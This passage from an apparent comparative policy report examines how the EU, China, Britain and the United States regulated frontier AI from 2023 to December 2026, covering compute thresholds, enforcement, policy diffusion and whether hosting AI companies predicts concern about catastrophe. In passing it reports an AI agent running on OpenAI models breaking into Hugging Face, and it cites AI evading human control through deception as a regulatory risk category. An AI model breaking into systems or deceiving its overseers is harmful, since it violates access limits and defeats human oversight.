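| United States: executive | 2 | 3? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1? | 0? | 3? |
| United States: Congress | 2? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four, the UK spoke most plainly about advanced AI, in Rishi Sunak's October speech and at the Bletchley summit. But it imposed no binding duties, and its testing of models was voluntary.

China gets full marks for AI duties because of its security assessments, register and penalties. It gets none for duties on catastrophic risk, since the rules mainly concerned content. Its score of 2 for words depends on the Bletchley Declaration, a joint text, and would be 1 if based only on China's own documents.

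Ursula von der Leyen warned the European Parliament of the risk of extinction from AI, but she led only the Commission and could not speak for the member states. Nobody could speak for Congress as a whole either. Its score reflects Chuck Schumer's forum on catastrophic risk, which most senators did not attend.

The American order named no penalty of its own, but it relied on the Defense Production Act, which makes it a crime to wilfully refuse to supply information. There is no public record of a punishment. The zero for enforcement is still doubtful, because officials can demand reports from companies without announcing it.

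If every doubtful entry were decided against the EU and in favour of the US executive, the US executive would lead by 4 to 3 on catastrophic risk. The ranking of those two is therefore uncertain, though the zeros for the other three cases are secure. Adding up the points also hides differences in severity, since a warning from the CAC counts as much as a large European fine.

If a stricter rule counted only duties in force on 31 December 2023, only China would score any points. The AI Act was not yet law. The US order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, so that duty was not due to begin until 28 January 2024. None of the four governments had a binding duty on catastrophic risk in force during 2023.

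### What the compute thresholds covered

The EU's systemic-risk duties and the American reporting duty depended mainly on training computation, and the American threshold was ten times as high. Training computation is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each parameter and token, two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition needed to run the token through the model, and roughly four are needed to work out how to adjust the parameter.

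A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, about the size of the largest Llama 2 model that Meta released in July 2023, would have used about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is about a twelfth of the EU threshold of 10^25 and less than a hundredth of the American threshold of 10^26. The developer would have had only the EU's basic duties and nothing to report to the US government. The same model would just pass the EU threshold if trained on 24 trillion tokens, but would need about 238 trillion to pass the American one.

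GPT-4's estimated training compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The EU's presumption of systemic risk would not apply if the true figure were half the estimate or less. The American rule would apply only if the true figure were more than five times the estimate, so the American result is less sensitive to error.

Officials also had to decide which computation counts. Under the AI Act, it includes work to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 111*). A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the main training run and another 15 percent on such work would cross the threshold, with a total of about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The American order counted both integer and floating-point operations, while the Act counts only floating-point ones. On the wording alone, a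 developer that did much of its training in integer arithmetic could exceed the American threshold but not the European one.

The Commission has to change the threshold when technical progress requires it, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The EU gets its point for duties before release because the two-week notification period can start as soon as a provider learns that a model will pass the threshold, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they may have to notify the AI Office before training ends.

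### The position in December 2026

| Instrument from 2023 | 31 December 2023 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Provisionally agreed | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| China's interim measures | In force | In force, with further rules added around them |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Testing by agreement with companies | Renamed the AI Security Institute, still testing by agreement |
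| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed, with reporting not yet due | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| US Senate licensing outline | Published | Never enacted |

The EU's duties applied for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It expects providers of the most advanced models to address loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). Uuk notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply,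 and GPT-4 is old enough to qualify for that delay.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety, security and independent testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

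*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. In one such incident in July, an agent running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

These requests make the EU's point for enforcement doubtful. They can lead to an evaluation, a fine or a model's removal from the market, but a company that answers them has not yet had to change anything.

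China's register has grown quickly, with 64 generative AI services filed with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan. They add that CAC teams audited companies mainly on how their models handled politically sensitive questions. The growth is therefore good evidence that the CAC enforces its content rules, but not evidence of whether it addresses weapons or loss of control.

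China added labelling rules in September 2025 and AI provisions in its Cybersecurity Law in January 2026, but still had no comprehensive AI law by mid-August, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Official concern has become more visible. Singer and Sheehan report that Xi Jinping warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks from AI, and that 16 Chinese companies made safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. Those commitments are voluntary, so China's score for duties on catastrophic risk is still zero.

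The American score has fallen to zero because President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office. In June 2026 he signed a new one, Executive Order 14409. It asks developers to let the government examine certain models for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is meant to determine which models qualify. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier version asked for 90 days, and that the final order forbids agencies from requiring licences or approval before release.

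The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Biden's order had not given officials that power. Scores based on published duties can therefore understate what a government does to a particular company. But a single intervention is a poor substitute for a rule, because other developers cannot tell from it what the government expects of them.

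Congress has still not enacted any binding duties on advanced AI. In July 2026 it had proposals before it that would require some models to be tested before release. According to Uuk, Democrats won both houses in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres.

British ministers have continued to speak strongly without imposing duties. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

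At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of systems that could build themselves without human control. He called for international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing.

On 19 October the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it investigate cyber incidents involving AI, with the details left to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the clause would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If she is right, it could give Britain its first binding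 duties on frontier developers. But the bill had not become law by early December. In October, Burnham's government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

The British and Chinese results have therefore lasted, while the American one has not. The EU's lead on catastrophic risk was insecure on paper in 2023, but by December 2026 none of the other 2023 instruments imposed a duty concerning such risk.

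### Testing without legal power

An institute that scores zero for duties can still be useful. Governments knew little about frontier models in 2023, and a badly designed law can require the wrong tests for years. The NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, argued this about models whose weights anyone can download. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build its capacity to oversee these models and collect better evidence, while keeping the option to restrict them later.

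British experience supports part of this argument. The institute began testing models more than two years before the Commission gained the power to evaluate any. Laws also need people who understand the models. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff and a panel of 60 independent scientists, according to Uuk. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants binding rules, but its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still calls the British institute's work "invaluable".

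The committee replies that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to unreleased models, incident reports, or action when officials and a company disagree about safety. In 2026 the institute lost access to some frontier models because the Trump administration blocked testing by bodies outside the United States. Access had resumed by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

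A British law might not have prevented that interruption, since the decision was made in Washington. But Parliament could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would have given the companies a commercial reason to press for access to be restored.

Binding duties are weaker if regulators cannot check what companies tell them. The most demanding EU duties rely on developers' own declarations, according to an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises in his newsletter. Its signatories want the EU to develop ways to verify claims about computation and test results.

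The Commons committee would keep the institute as a source of technical evidence and create a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training or stop a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This is more convincing than relying on voluntary testing indefinitely. The NTIA's argument justified gathering evidence before deciding whether to intervene, and by December 2026 the British institute had been gathering it for three years. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko, the engineer who had doubted long-term predictions about AI in 2023, has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the institute. The government has so far rejected a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

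## How far the governments influenced one another

Comparing governments works best when each makes its choice alone. If Britain and the United States separately decided they needed an AI safety institute, their decisions are two pieces of evidence about what leads governments to test AI, but closer to one if either copied the other. Francis Galton raised this objection in the 1880s against the anthropologist Edward Tylor, who had looked for patterns in the marriage customs of about 350 societies without knowing which had taken those customs from their neighbours.

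In 2023, officials from the EU, China, the UK and the US read one another's published drafts and met at the same summit. Those from the EU, the UK and the US also listened to some of the same experts.

### Four routes of influence

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice changes another's. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied it through the smoking restrictions that the 675 largest American cities adopted between 1975 and 2000. They distinguish four routes:

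- Learning: officials judge whether a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it did.
- Competition: officials consider what they would gain or lose economically if neighbours had a policy and they did not, or the reverse. This can discourage a policy as well as spread it.
- Imitation: officials copy another government in order to resemble it, with little thought about the results.
- Pressure, which Shipan and Volden call coercion: one government uses trade, money, legal authority or an international body to change what another does.

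Shipan and Volden illustrate the difference between learning and imitation by comparing a child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it with one who follows an older brother off the garage roof. They found evidence that policies spread between cities through learning, imitation, economic competition and coercion. Imitation's effect was the shortest-lived, and larger cities learned more and imitated less. Even with 25 years of data on hundreds of cities, they warned that one event can fit several of these explanations. For example, a neighbouring city's restaurant smoking ban gives a council something to learn from and may also move customers across the boundary.

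Governments could hardly learn from one another in this sense about frontier AI in 2023, because none had tested or regulated such models for long enough to know what worked. They could still borrow untested ideas. The clearest example is the recital on systemic risk in the AI Act draft of 6 December, which cites "international approaches" as the source of its list of dangers.

Governments themselves cited competition, as when Italy, France and Germany appealed to the global AI race. The Decoder reported that Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, linked lighter rules to playing in the world's top AI league. It also reported that the three governments worried that a code binding only the largest providers, mainly American, would reduce trust in smaller European ones. This helps to explain why they opposed a two-tier system that seemed to favour their own start-ups.

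Rishi Sunak put mild pressure on other governments before the Bletchley summit when he tried to get them to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm" in a declaration with no legal force. The EU puts much stronger pressure on its own members, but this is influence within one of the four cases rather than between them. France cannot keep looser rules for AI models once the AI Act applies, just as some American cities could not keep smoking rules that their state had overruled.

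Imitation is the hardest route to document because it depends on motive. The likeliest example from 2023 is the pair of safety institutes.

### Foreign ideas in Chinese regulation

Chinese regulators had used foreign ideas well before ChatGPT. Sheehan found that almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The first, in August 2018, described a US military project to detect fake videos. Tencent's 2020 report on "deep synthesis", the term regulators later adopted, outlined American and European legislative proposals.

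While the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was consulting on its recommendation rules, an expert pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. Like that directory, China's algorithm registry publishes a short description of what an algorithm does and sometimes of its training data. But the directory lets citizens check on their government, while the registry covers private companies.

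Sheehan calls New York only a possible source for the registry, and the idea could also have come from within China. The legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for an algorithm registry in 2016, Chinese authorities had long kept registers of items such as construction projects and published books, and the CAC had created one for blockchains in 2019. The documented contact with an American idea therefore doesn't establish that the idea influenced the registry.

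These examples also predate the 2023 generative AI measures. They make it more plausible that the CAC looked abroad that year, but they don't show that it took any specific clause from another government. The foreign event that plainly changed Chinese policy was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

### The Hiroshima process

The Hiroshima process is a set of talks on AI that the G7 countries began in May 2023, when Japan chaired the group. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy are G7 members, and the EU takes part in G7 meetings, but China does not. On 30 October the G7 leaders published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

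Nineteen days later, Italy, France and Germany wrote that codes for foundation models "could follow principles defined at the G7 level through the Hiroshima process". They named their source, so the borrowing is proven, but it is less clearly foreign influence, because all three belonged to the G7 and had helped to agree the principles. In the same sentence they also cited Article 69 of the draft AI Act, which already encouraged voluntary codes. The G7 gave them material and some prestige for an approach already in the draft Act.

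The three governments wanted a code in place of legal duties, but by 6 December the Commission had used the same G7 work in the law itself, putting much of the G7 code's list of dangers into a recital. In July seven American companies had promised the White House to examine whether their models could copy themselves. The G7 code asks developers to consider the same risk, and the December recital includes it.

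The sequence of texts is the best evidence that concern about loss of control spread from Washington to Brussels, although American officials may not have raised it at the G7 themselves. Any influence was limited to the list of risks, because the European Parliament had already been demanding legal duties for foundation models since June.

### *Frontier AI Regulation*

Governments can also adopt similar policies because they read the same experts. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They hoped regulation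 would spread, and named the United States and Britain as natural leaders whose example could inspire other countries.

"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A footnote explains that the paper avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was using it in the AI Act. The EU's draft law had therefore already influenced the terms used in a paper about regulation elsewhere.

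Two months later the British government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It also published a guide called *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites alongside the July paper. The government may have taken the term "frontier" from the paper, but four leading developers had also used it in late July, when they founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. British officials used the term differently from the paper, for the most capable models whether or not they might be dangerous. Some of the paper's authors had preferred a definition closer to that one.

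President Biden's executive order is a much closer match. Anderljung and colleagues give four examples of dangerous capabilities, and all but persuasive disinformation appear in the same sequence in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model: weapons help for non-experts, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. The paper describes the last of these as "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order uses almost the same words, which two groups of drafters would be unlikely to choose independently.

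However, the paper was revised on 7 November, eight days after Biden signed the order. Unless the July version had the same wording, the match doesn't prove that the White House borrowed from the paper. The July version probably did, since the examples belong to the paper's central definition. The revised paper also mentions 10^26 FLOP, the order's reporting threshold, as one possible cut-off. This is weaker evidence, because the figure is a passing example in an appendix and could easily have been added in the revision.

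If the White House did use the paper, that would support the expert-access explanation rather than show one government copying another. But experts who advise several governments make those governments less independent of one another, just as copying does. Markus Anderljung, the paper's first author, has also proposed British AI regulation with Ritchie and colleagues. Lennart Heim, who gave feedback on the paper, later co-wrote a study of compute thresholds for the European Commission's research centre.

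### Compute thresholds in Washington and Brussels

The Spanish presidency proposed its compute test thirteen days before Biden signed the American order, so Brussels did not copy the test from the order.

On 28 November a Council draft set the European threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as the American one. Negotiators may well have copied a figure that they could defend as already in use, but a match would not be very surprising even if they hadn't, because they were choosing among powers of ten and few were plausible. A threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered GPT-4, while 10^27 was far above any model then on the market. Eight days later, the Commission proposed 10^25 instead.

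The two rules also differ in design. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the US executive order, unlike the EU's AI Act, does not specify whether computation used for fine-tuning counts toward the threshold. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) judges both rules to be mostly in line with its recommendations, which suggests that US and EU officials could have followed the same technical reasoning.

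According to an editors' note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote, the Commission's research centre had advised on the Act since 2020 but began its internal study of the technical questions in the chapter on general-purpose models only after the December 2023 deal. The centre concluded that those questions needed more work. Negotiators therefore had to pick a number before that study existed, which would have made an existing foreign figure attractive. This is a reason to suspect borrowing, though no published record shows who suggested either figure or why.

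The EU kept its threshold after President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, so the European rule no longer depended on US policy, even if Washington had influenced the original choice. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were about to pass the threshold and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated.

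### The order, the summit and the two institutes

Biden signed his order on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit and on the day the G7 published its code. The White House may have chosen the date to get American rules into the news before Sunak's guests arrived, though showing this would take a memo or a participant's account. That motive can't explain much of the order's content, because the White House had said in July that it was preparing an order, and officials could not have agreed on such a long document in a few days.

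The case for influence is stronger for the institutes. Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced one with the same name six days later, in London. The shared name is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the two governments were in regular contact before the summit, but it could have come from either coordination or imitation.

The work of the British and American AI safety institutes grew out of separate domestic efforts, Britain's taskforce and the testing guidelines that Biden's order had assigned to the standards agency NIST. If American officials chose the same name to show alignment with Britain, this was imitation in Shipan and Volden's sense, but the matching names do not prove that motive.

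### The statistical cost

A simple calculation shows how much information dependence can remove. Suppose that a researcher measures the same thing in *n* cases, such as how strongly each government reacted to ChatGPT, and that every pair of cases has the same correlation *r*. When *r* = 0 the cases are unrelated, and when *r* = 1 each is a copy of the others. If each measurement has variance *σ*², the variance of their average is

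(*σ*² ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For independent cases it would be *σ*² ÷ *n*. The effective number, meaning the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average, is therefore

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For four governments with *r* = 0.5, this gives 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. More cases do not help much:

| Assumed correlation | Effective number from 4 cases | Effective number from 20 cases |
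|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of *r* = 0.5 between each pair of governments, even a thousand governments would provide less information than two independent ones. Nobody has measured *r* for AI policy in 2023, so 0.5 is only an assumption. The real correlation surely differs between pairs, since Britain and the United States had much closer contact than Britain and China.

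The formula applies to averages and overstates the uncertainty in differences. The variance of the difference between two cases is 2*σ*²(1 − *r*), which falls as *r* rises because influences that both cases share cancel out. Dependence therefore most weakens claims about what the governments had in common, for example that all four took up generative AI within months of ChatGPT. It has less effect on contrasts, such as the one between a European law and a British testing body.

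Influence can also push governments apart. Ritchie and colleagues quote the British technology secretary Oliver Dowden, who wrote in 2021 that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". Michelle Donelan gave a similar reason for the 2023 white paper. Some of the contrast between Britain and the EU thus exists because British ministers wanted to be different, so domestic institutions do not explain all of it.

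### Other limits of the comparison

Besides the general problem of having few cases, the choice of these particular ones creates three difficulties.

The EU has no army or intelligence service of its own, and its strongest tool is law for the single market. Its choice to respond to a danger with market regulation is therefore weaker evidence of how seriously it takes the danger than the same choice by the US would be. Its member states also act separately. In a single month, France was negotiating the AI Act, taking part in the G7 talks and trying to support its own AI companies.

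This report compares these four jurisdictions partly because they matter most to AI, which makes them untypical. All of them had large markets, ambitions to lead and some reason to fear rivals, so the comparison cannot show how a government without these would have behaved. None of the four ignored advanced AI throughout 2023. The US Congress came closest, but it held hearings, and the White House was active. The findings may not apply to Brazil, India or Canada.

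The four governments' policies were at different stages when ChatGPT appeared. The EU was negotiating a bill, China had just signed its second algorithm regulation, Britain was preparing a white paper, and the White House had recently published a non-binding blueprint. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, the EU might already have had a finished AI Act with no duties based on a model's general abilities. Commission officials might then have responded with guidance and voluntary testing, much as Britain did. Some of the differences between the four may therefore be due more to timing than to lasting features of their politics.

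### What the documents can still establish

The dates of documents can rule out some influences, whatever the value of *r*. The Council agreed on duties for general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, so it cannot have taken them from the other three governments' 2023 measures. The American pledges and the British turn towards safety probably came too late to soften China's measures, which the CAC had reportedly approved by late May 2023.

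Documents can also prove influence when the drafters name their source, as the three European governments did with the Hiroshima process. Such evidence can show that a foreign text affected a particular clause, but not how often governments borrow from one another.

The evidence of influence is also uneven. Successive drafts of the AI Act became public, so anyone can see when the figure of 10^26 was added and removed. The White House published only the final version of its order, and the CAC published one draft and the final text. European borrowing is therefore much easier to detect, and the EU may appear to have borrowed the most partly because its drafts leaked.

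## Whether hosting frontier AI companies predicts concern about catastrophe

The US and the UK, which both announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, also hosted the best-known AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind in London. Perhaps governments that host leading AI companies took up catastrophic risk sooner because they had better information, closer contact with developers or more to lose.

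James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, made a similar argument on 18 July 2023, when he chaired the UN Security Council's first debate on AI (*9381st meeting*, 2023). He said Britain was holding the Bletchley summit because it was home to many "trail-blazing AI developers" and leading safety researchers.

The opposite prediction is just as plausible, because hosts get jobs, tax revenue and prestige from AI companies and so may protect them from rules. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing overseas investment may explain why Britain's Labour government delayed its promised AI law. Peter Kyle, then its technology secretary, said some companies were spending more on innovation than the whole British state and that ministers should show "a sense of humility".

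The argument that hosts have more to lose supports this second prediction better than the first. A pathogen designed with an American model could kill people anywhere, so hosting gives a country no special reason to fear catastrophe, but regulation might drive away its AI industry. Governments also learn less from hosting these companies than one might expect. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the Security Council that companies knew more than governments because nobody had agreed on how to test frontier models. Britain had hosted DeepMind for 13 years when Ian Hogarth found just one frontier AI researcher in its technology department.

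### Who counts as a host

Strictly defined, a host is a country where a frontier developer has its headquarters. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, Google's PaLM 2 about 7 × 10^24 and Anthropic's Claude 2 about 4 × 10^24. If a frontier developer is one that used at least a tenth as much computation as GPT-4 took, these three American companies qualify. Meta and China's Baidu do not, based on the figures they had disclosed.

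A fourth developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, also passes. This state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B in September 2023. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) put the model's training computation at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as Claude 2's. Few people thought Falcon was as capable as Claude 2, so it is doubtful whether the United Arab Emirates (UAE) counts as the host of a frontier AI company.

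The looser definition also counts a country as a host if it has a laboratory that leads work on a frontier developer's main models. Britain hosted a frontier developer in 2023 only under this definition, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014.

Rahman and colleagues had the same difficulty when they sorted 81 large models by country. They credited 43 to the United States, 19 to China and 6, all from DeepMind, to Britain. After DeepMind merged with another Google team in April 2023, they classed its models as multinational. Under this classification, Britain stopped producing large models a few weeks before Rishi Sunak took up AI safety, although the researchers were still in London.

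The looser definition can also include too many countries. Google had AI researchers in Canada, France, Israel and Japan, and if every research office counted, almost any rich country would be a host.

### Twelve governments before Bletchley

A wider comparison adds eight countries to the original four governments. A government meets the test if an official statement it made before 1 November 2023 named a catastrophe from AI or a route to one, such as biological weapons or loss of human control. This corresponds to a score of at least 2 on the report's earlier scale for words. Signing the Bletchley Declaration does not count, because all twelve governments endorsed it.

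For most of the added countries, the evidence is a single speech, either from the July debate or from *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection covering the UN General Assembly in September. Canada, Germany and Singapore have no score. None had a seat on the Security Council that year, and scoring them fairly would require searching their ministers' statements at home.

A hit is a host that named such a danger or a non-host that did not.

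| Government | Main model developer in 2023 | Clearest statement before Bletchley | Names a catastrophe or route? | By headquarters | By laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (executive) | OpenAI | July pledges and October order on weapons and self-replication | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Sunak's October speech on extinction | Yes | Miss | Hit |
| China | Baidu | July call to prevent "risks beyond human control" | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
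| European Union | Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Von der Leyen's September speech on extinction | Yes | Miss | Miss |
| France | Mistral | July speech on cyberattacks, disinformation and warfare | No | Hit | Hit |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha | Not scored | – | – | – |
| Canada | Cohere | Not scored | – | – | – |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | Netanyahu's September warning that machines might control humans | Yes | Miss | Miss |
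| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | July speech on extremism, bias and the danger of overregulation | No | Hit? | Hit? |
| Japan | No clear leader | July statement that people "can and should control AI" | No | Hit | Hit |
| South Korea | Naver | September plan for a global AI forum | No | Hit | Hit |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | Not scored | – | – | – |

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". This is clearer than the principle of human control that Xi Jinping announced in October, and it means China's earlier score for words depends less on the Bletchley Declaration. But Zhang said it alongside a warning about autonomous weapons, so he may have been referring only to those weapons.

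Excluding China, the hosting claim is correct in five of eight cases if hosts are defined by where companies have their headquarters, and in six of eight if they are defined by where companies have laboratories. Counting the UAE as a host lowers the number of correct cases by one under each definition.

Even six hits out of eight is weak evidence. Four of the eight governments named a catastrophe or a route to one, including both hosts under the looser definition. If hosting made no difference, the probability that both hosts would be among those four is

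(4 ÷ 8) × (3 ÷ 7) ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. Under the strict definition there is only one host, and the probability is one in two.

The comparison is also biased in favour of the hosting claim, because the American and British scores come from a year of documents, while most of the "no" entries each come from a single speech. The US would also have scored "no" on its speech in the July debate, in which its representative listed misinformation, bias, cyber operations and human rights abuses but named no catastrophe. Three days later, the White House published company pledges that covered biological weapons and self-replication. A similar search of Japanese or South Korean documents might show that some countries counted as supporting the claim are evidence against it.

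The order of events supports the hosting claim better. Sunak discussed existential threats with company heads in May and the White House obtained its pledges in July, while Ursula von der Leyen and Benjamin Netanyahu gave their warnings in September. But hosting cannot explain why any of this happened in 2023, because DeepMind had been in London since 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco since 2015.

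### Fifteen governments in one debate

The Security Council debate allows a fairer comparison because all 15 members spoke on the same subject on the same morning. They had just heard from Clark and from Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who had signed the extinction statement in May. Zeng told them that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction.

Of the two clear hosts, Britain warned that AI could help states and others get weapons of mass destruction, but the United States named no comparable danger. At least four of the other 13 members named one. Brazil warned about new pathogens and Albania about biological weapons. Ecuador's ambassador described the alignment problem as how to ensure that AI will "serve us rather than destroy us". Mozambique's deputy foreign minister mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" and wanted a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk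 emerged.

None of these four countries had a frontier developer, so clearly a government could express concern without hosting one. But these countries also had less to lose by expressing it. A treaty on frontier AI would burden Mozambique very little, while the American representative spoke for a government that was negotiating with the companies the treaty would bind.

### France and its challenger

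France's example suggests that hosting a company trying to catch up may differ from hosting one already ahead. On 14 June 2023, President Emmanuel Macron shared a stage in Paris with Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, and promised to "invest like crazy" in AI. Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, report that Mistral was four weeks old and had just raised $113 million without a product.

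At the same trade fair, Macron said that innovation was the priority and that narrowly drawn rules would make innovation more rigid, according to Kramer Levin's *France’s take on artificial intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. By November, France was opposing legal duties for foundation models in the AI Act negotiations, where Mistral was lobbying. On 11 December, after the deal on the Act, Macron called the rules "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). He said Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and cited Mistral as an example of French genius, Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder* reported.

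Mensch argued, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), that a language model is like the programming language C. Criminals can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware, not the language. The comparison works for uses such as screening job applicants. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a language model might explain to a novice how to grow a virus, which a programming language cannot do.

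Leaders and challengers could reasonably want different rules. Suppose safety testing costs a developer $5 million, an invented figure. That is about 4.4 percent of what Mistral raised in June, but 0.05 percent of the $10 billion that Microsoft reportedly invested in OpenAI. A leader may also do much of the testing already, and it gains if the cost deters competitors. A government with a leader can therefore support modest duties on frontier models without much resistance from its main company. A challenger will probably tell its government that the same duties would be ruinous.

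China partly fits this pattern, because its regulators relaxed their draft rules while officials thought Chinese companies were behind. But those rules mainly concerned content, so they provide little evidence about whether hosting a challenger makes a government less willing to address the risk of catastrophe.

France's history offers some support. In 2022, before Mistral existed, France put duties for general-purpose systems back into the draft AI Act. But it still accepted rules for systems in November 2023, so its position changed less than it appears to have.

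Italy and Israel also provide evidence against the idea that a national challenger was decisive. Italy joined France and Germany in opposing duties on foundation models, although it had no developer comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Israel had a challenger in AI21 Labs, yet Netanyahu gave one of the starkest warnings of any national leader that year. Italy was opposing regulation, however, while Netanyahu's speech imposed no duties on AI21 Labs. A challenger may make a government resist costly rules without making it deny the danger.

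Macron also favoured investment before Mistral had much of a business to protect. He probably already wanted a French AI industry and saw Mistral as the best chance of getting one. If so, the company strengthened a position he already held, and its influence is hard to separate from his own ambition.

### Separating companies from experts

The British case cannot show whether companies or experts mattered more, because Britain had both close together. Ritchie and colleagues date British concern about catastrophic AI risk to around 2012 and connect it with DeepMind's progress. Nick Bostrom worked on the subject at Oxford, and the head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk signed the pause letter in 2023. James Cleverly mentioned developers and safety researchers in the same sentence.

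The United States has the same problem, since the Center for AI Safety is in the same city as OpenAI and Anthropic. Hosting can also create expert access, because a leading laboratory attracts researchers who study its risks, and some of them later advise governments. In that case, hosting affects government concern through expert access.

Countries that had either frontier companies or access to leading AI experts, but not both, are more useful for telling which mattered. Canada is probably the best test of expert access without hosting. Yoshua Bengio worked in Montreal and sat on the government's advisory council on AI, Geoffrey Hinton had spent decades at the University of Toronto, and the country's main developer, Cohere, was well behind the frontier. If experts mattered more than companies, Canadian ministers should have spoken about catastrophe early. Their statements from May to October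 2023 are the most valuable evidence missing from this comparison.

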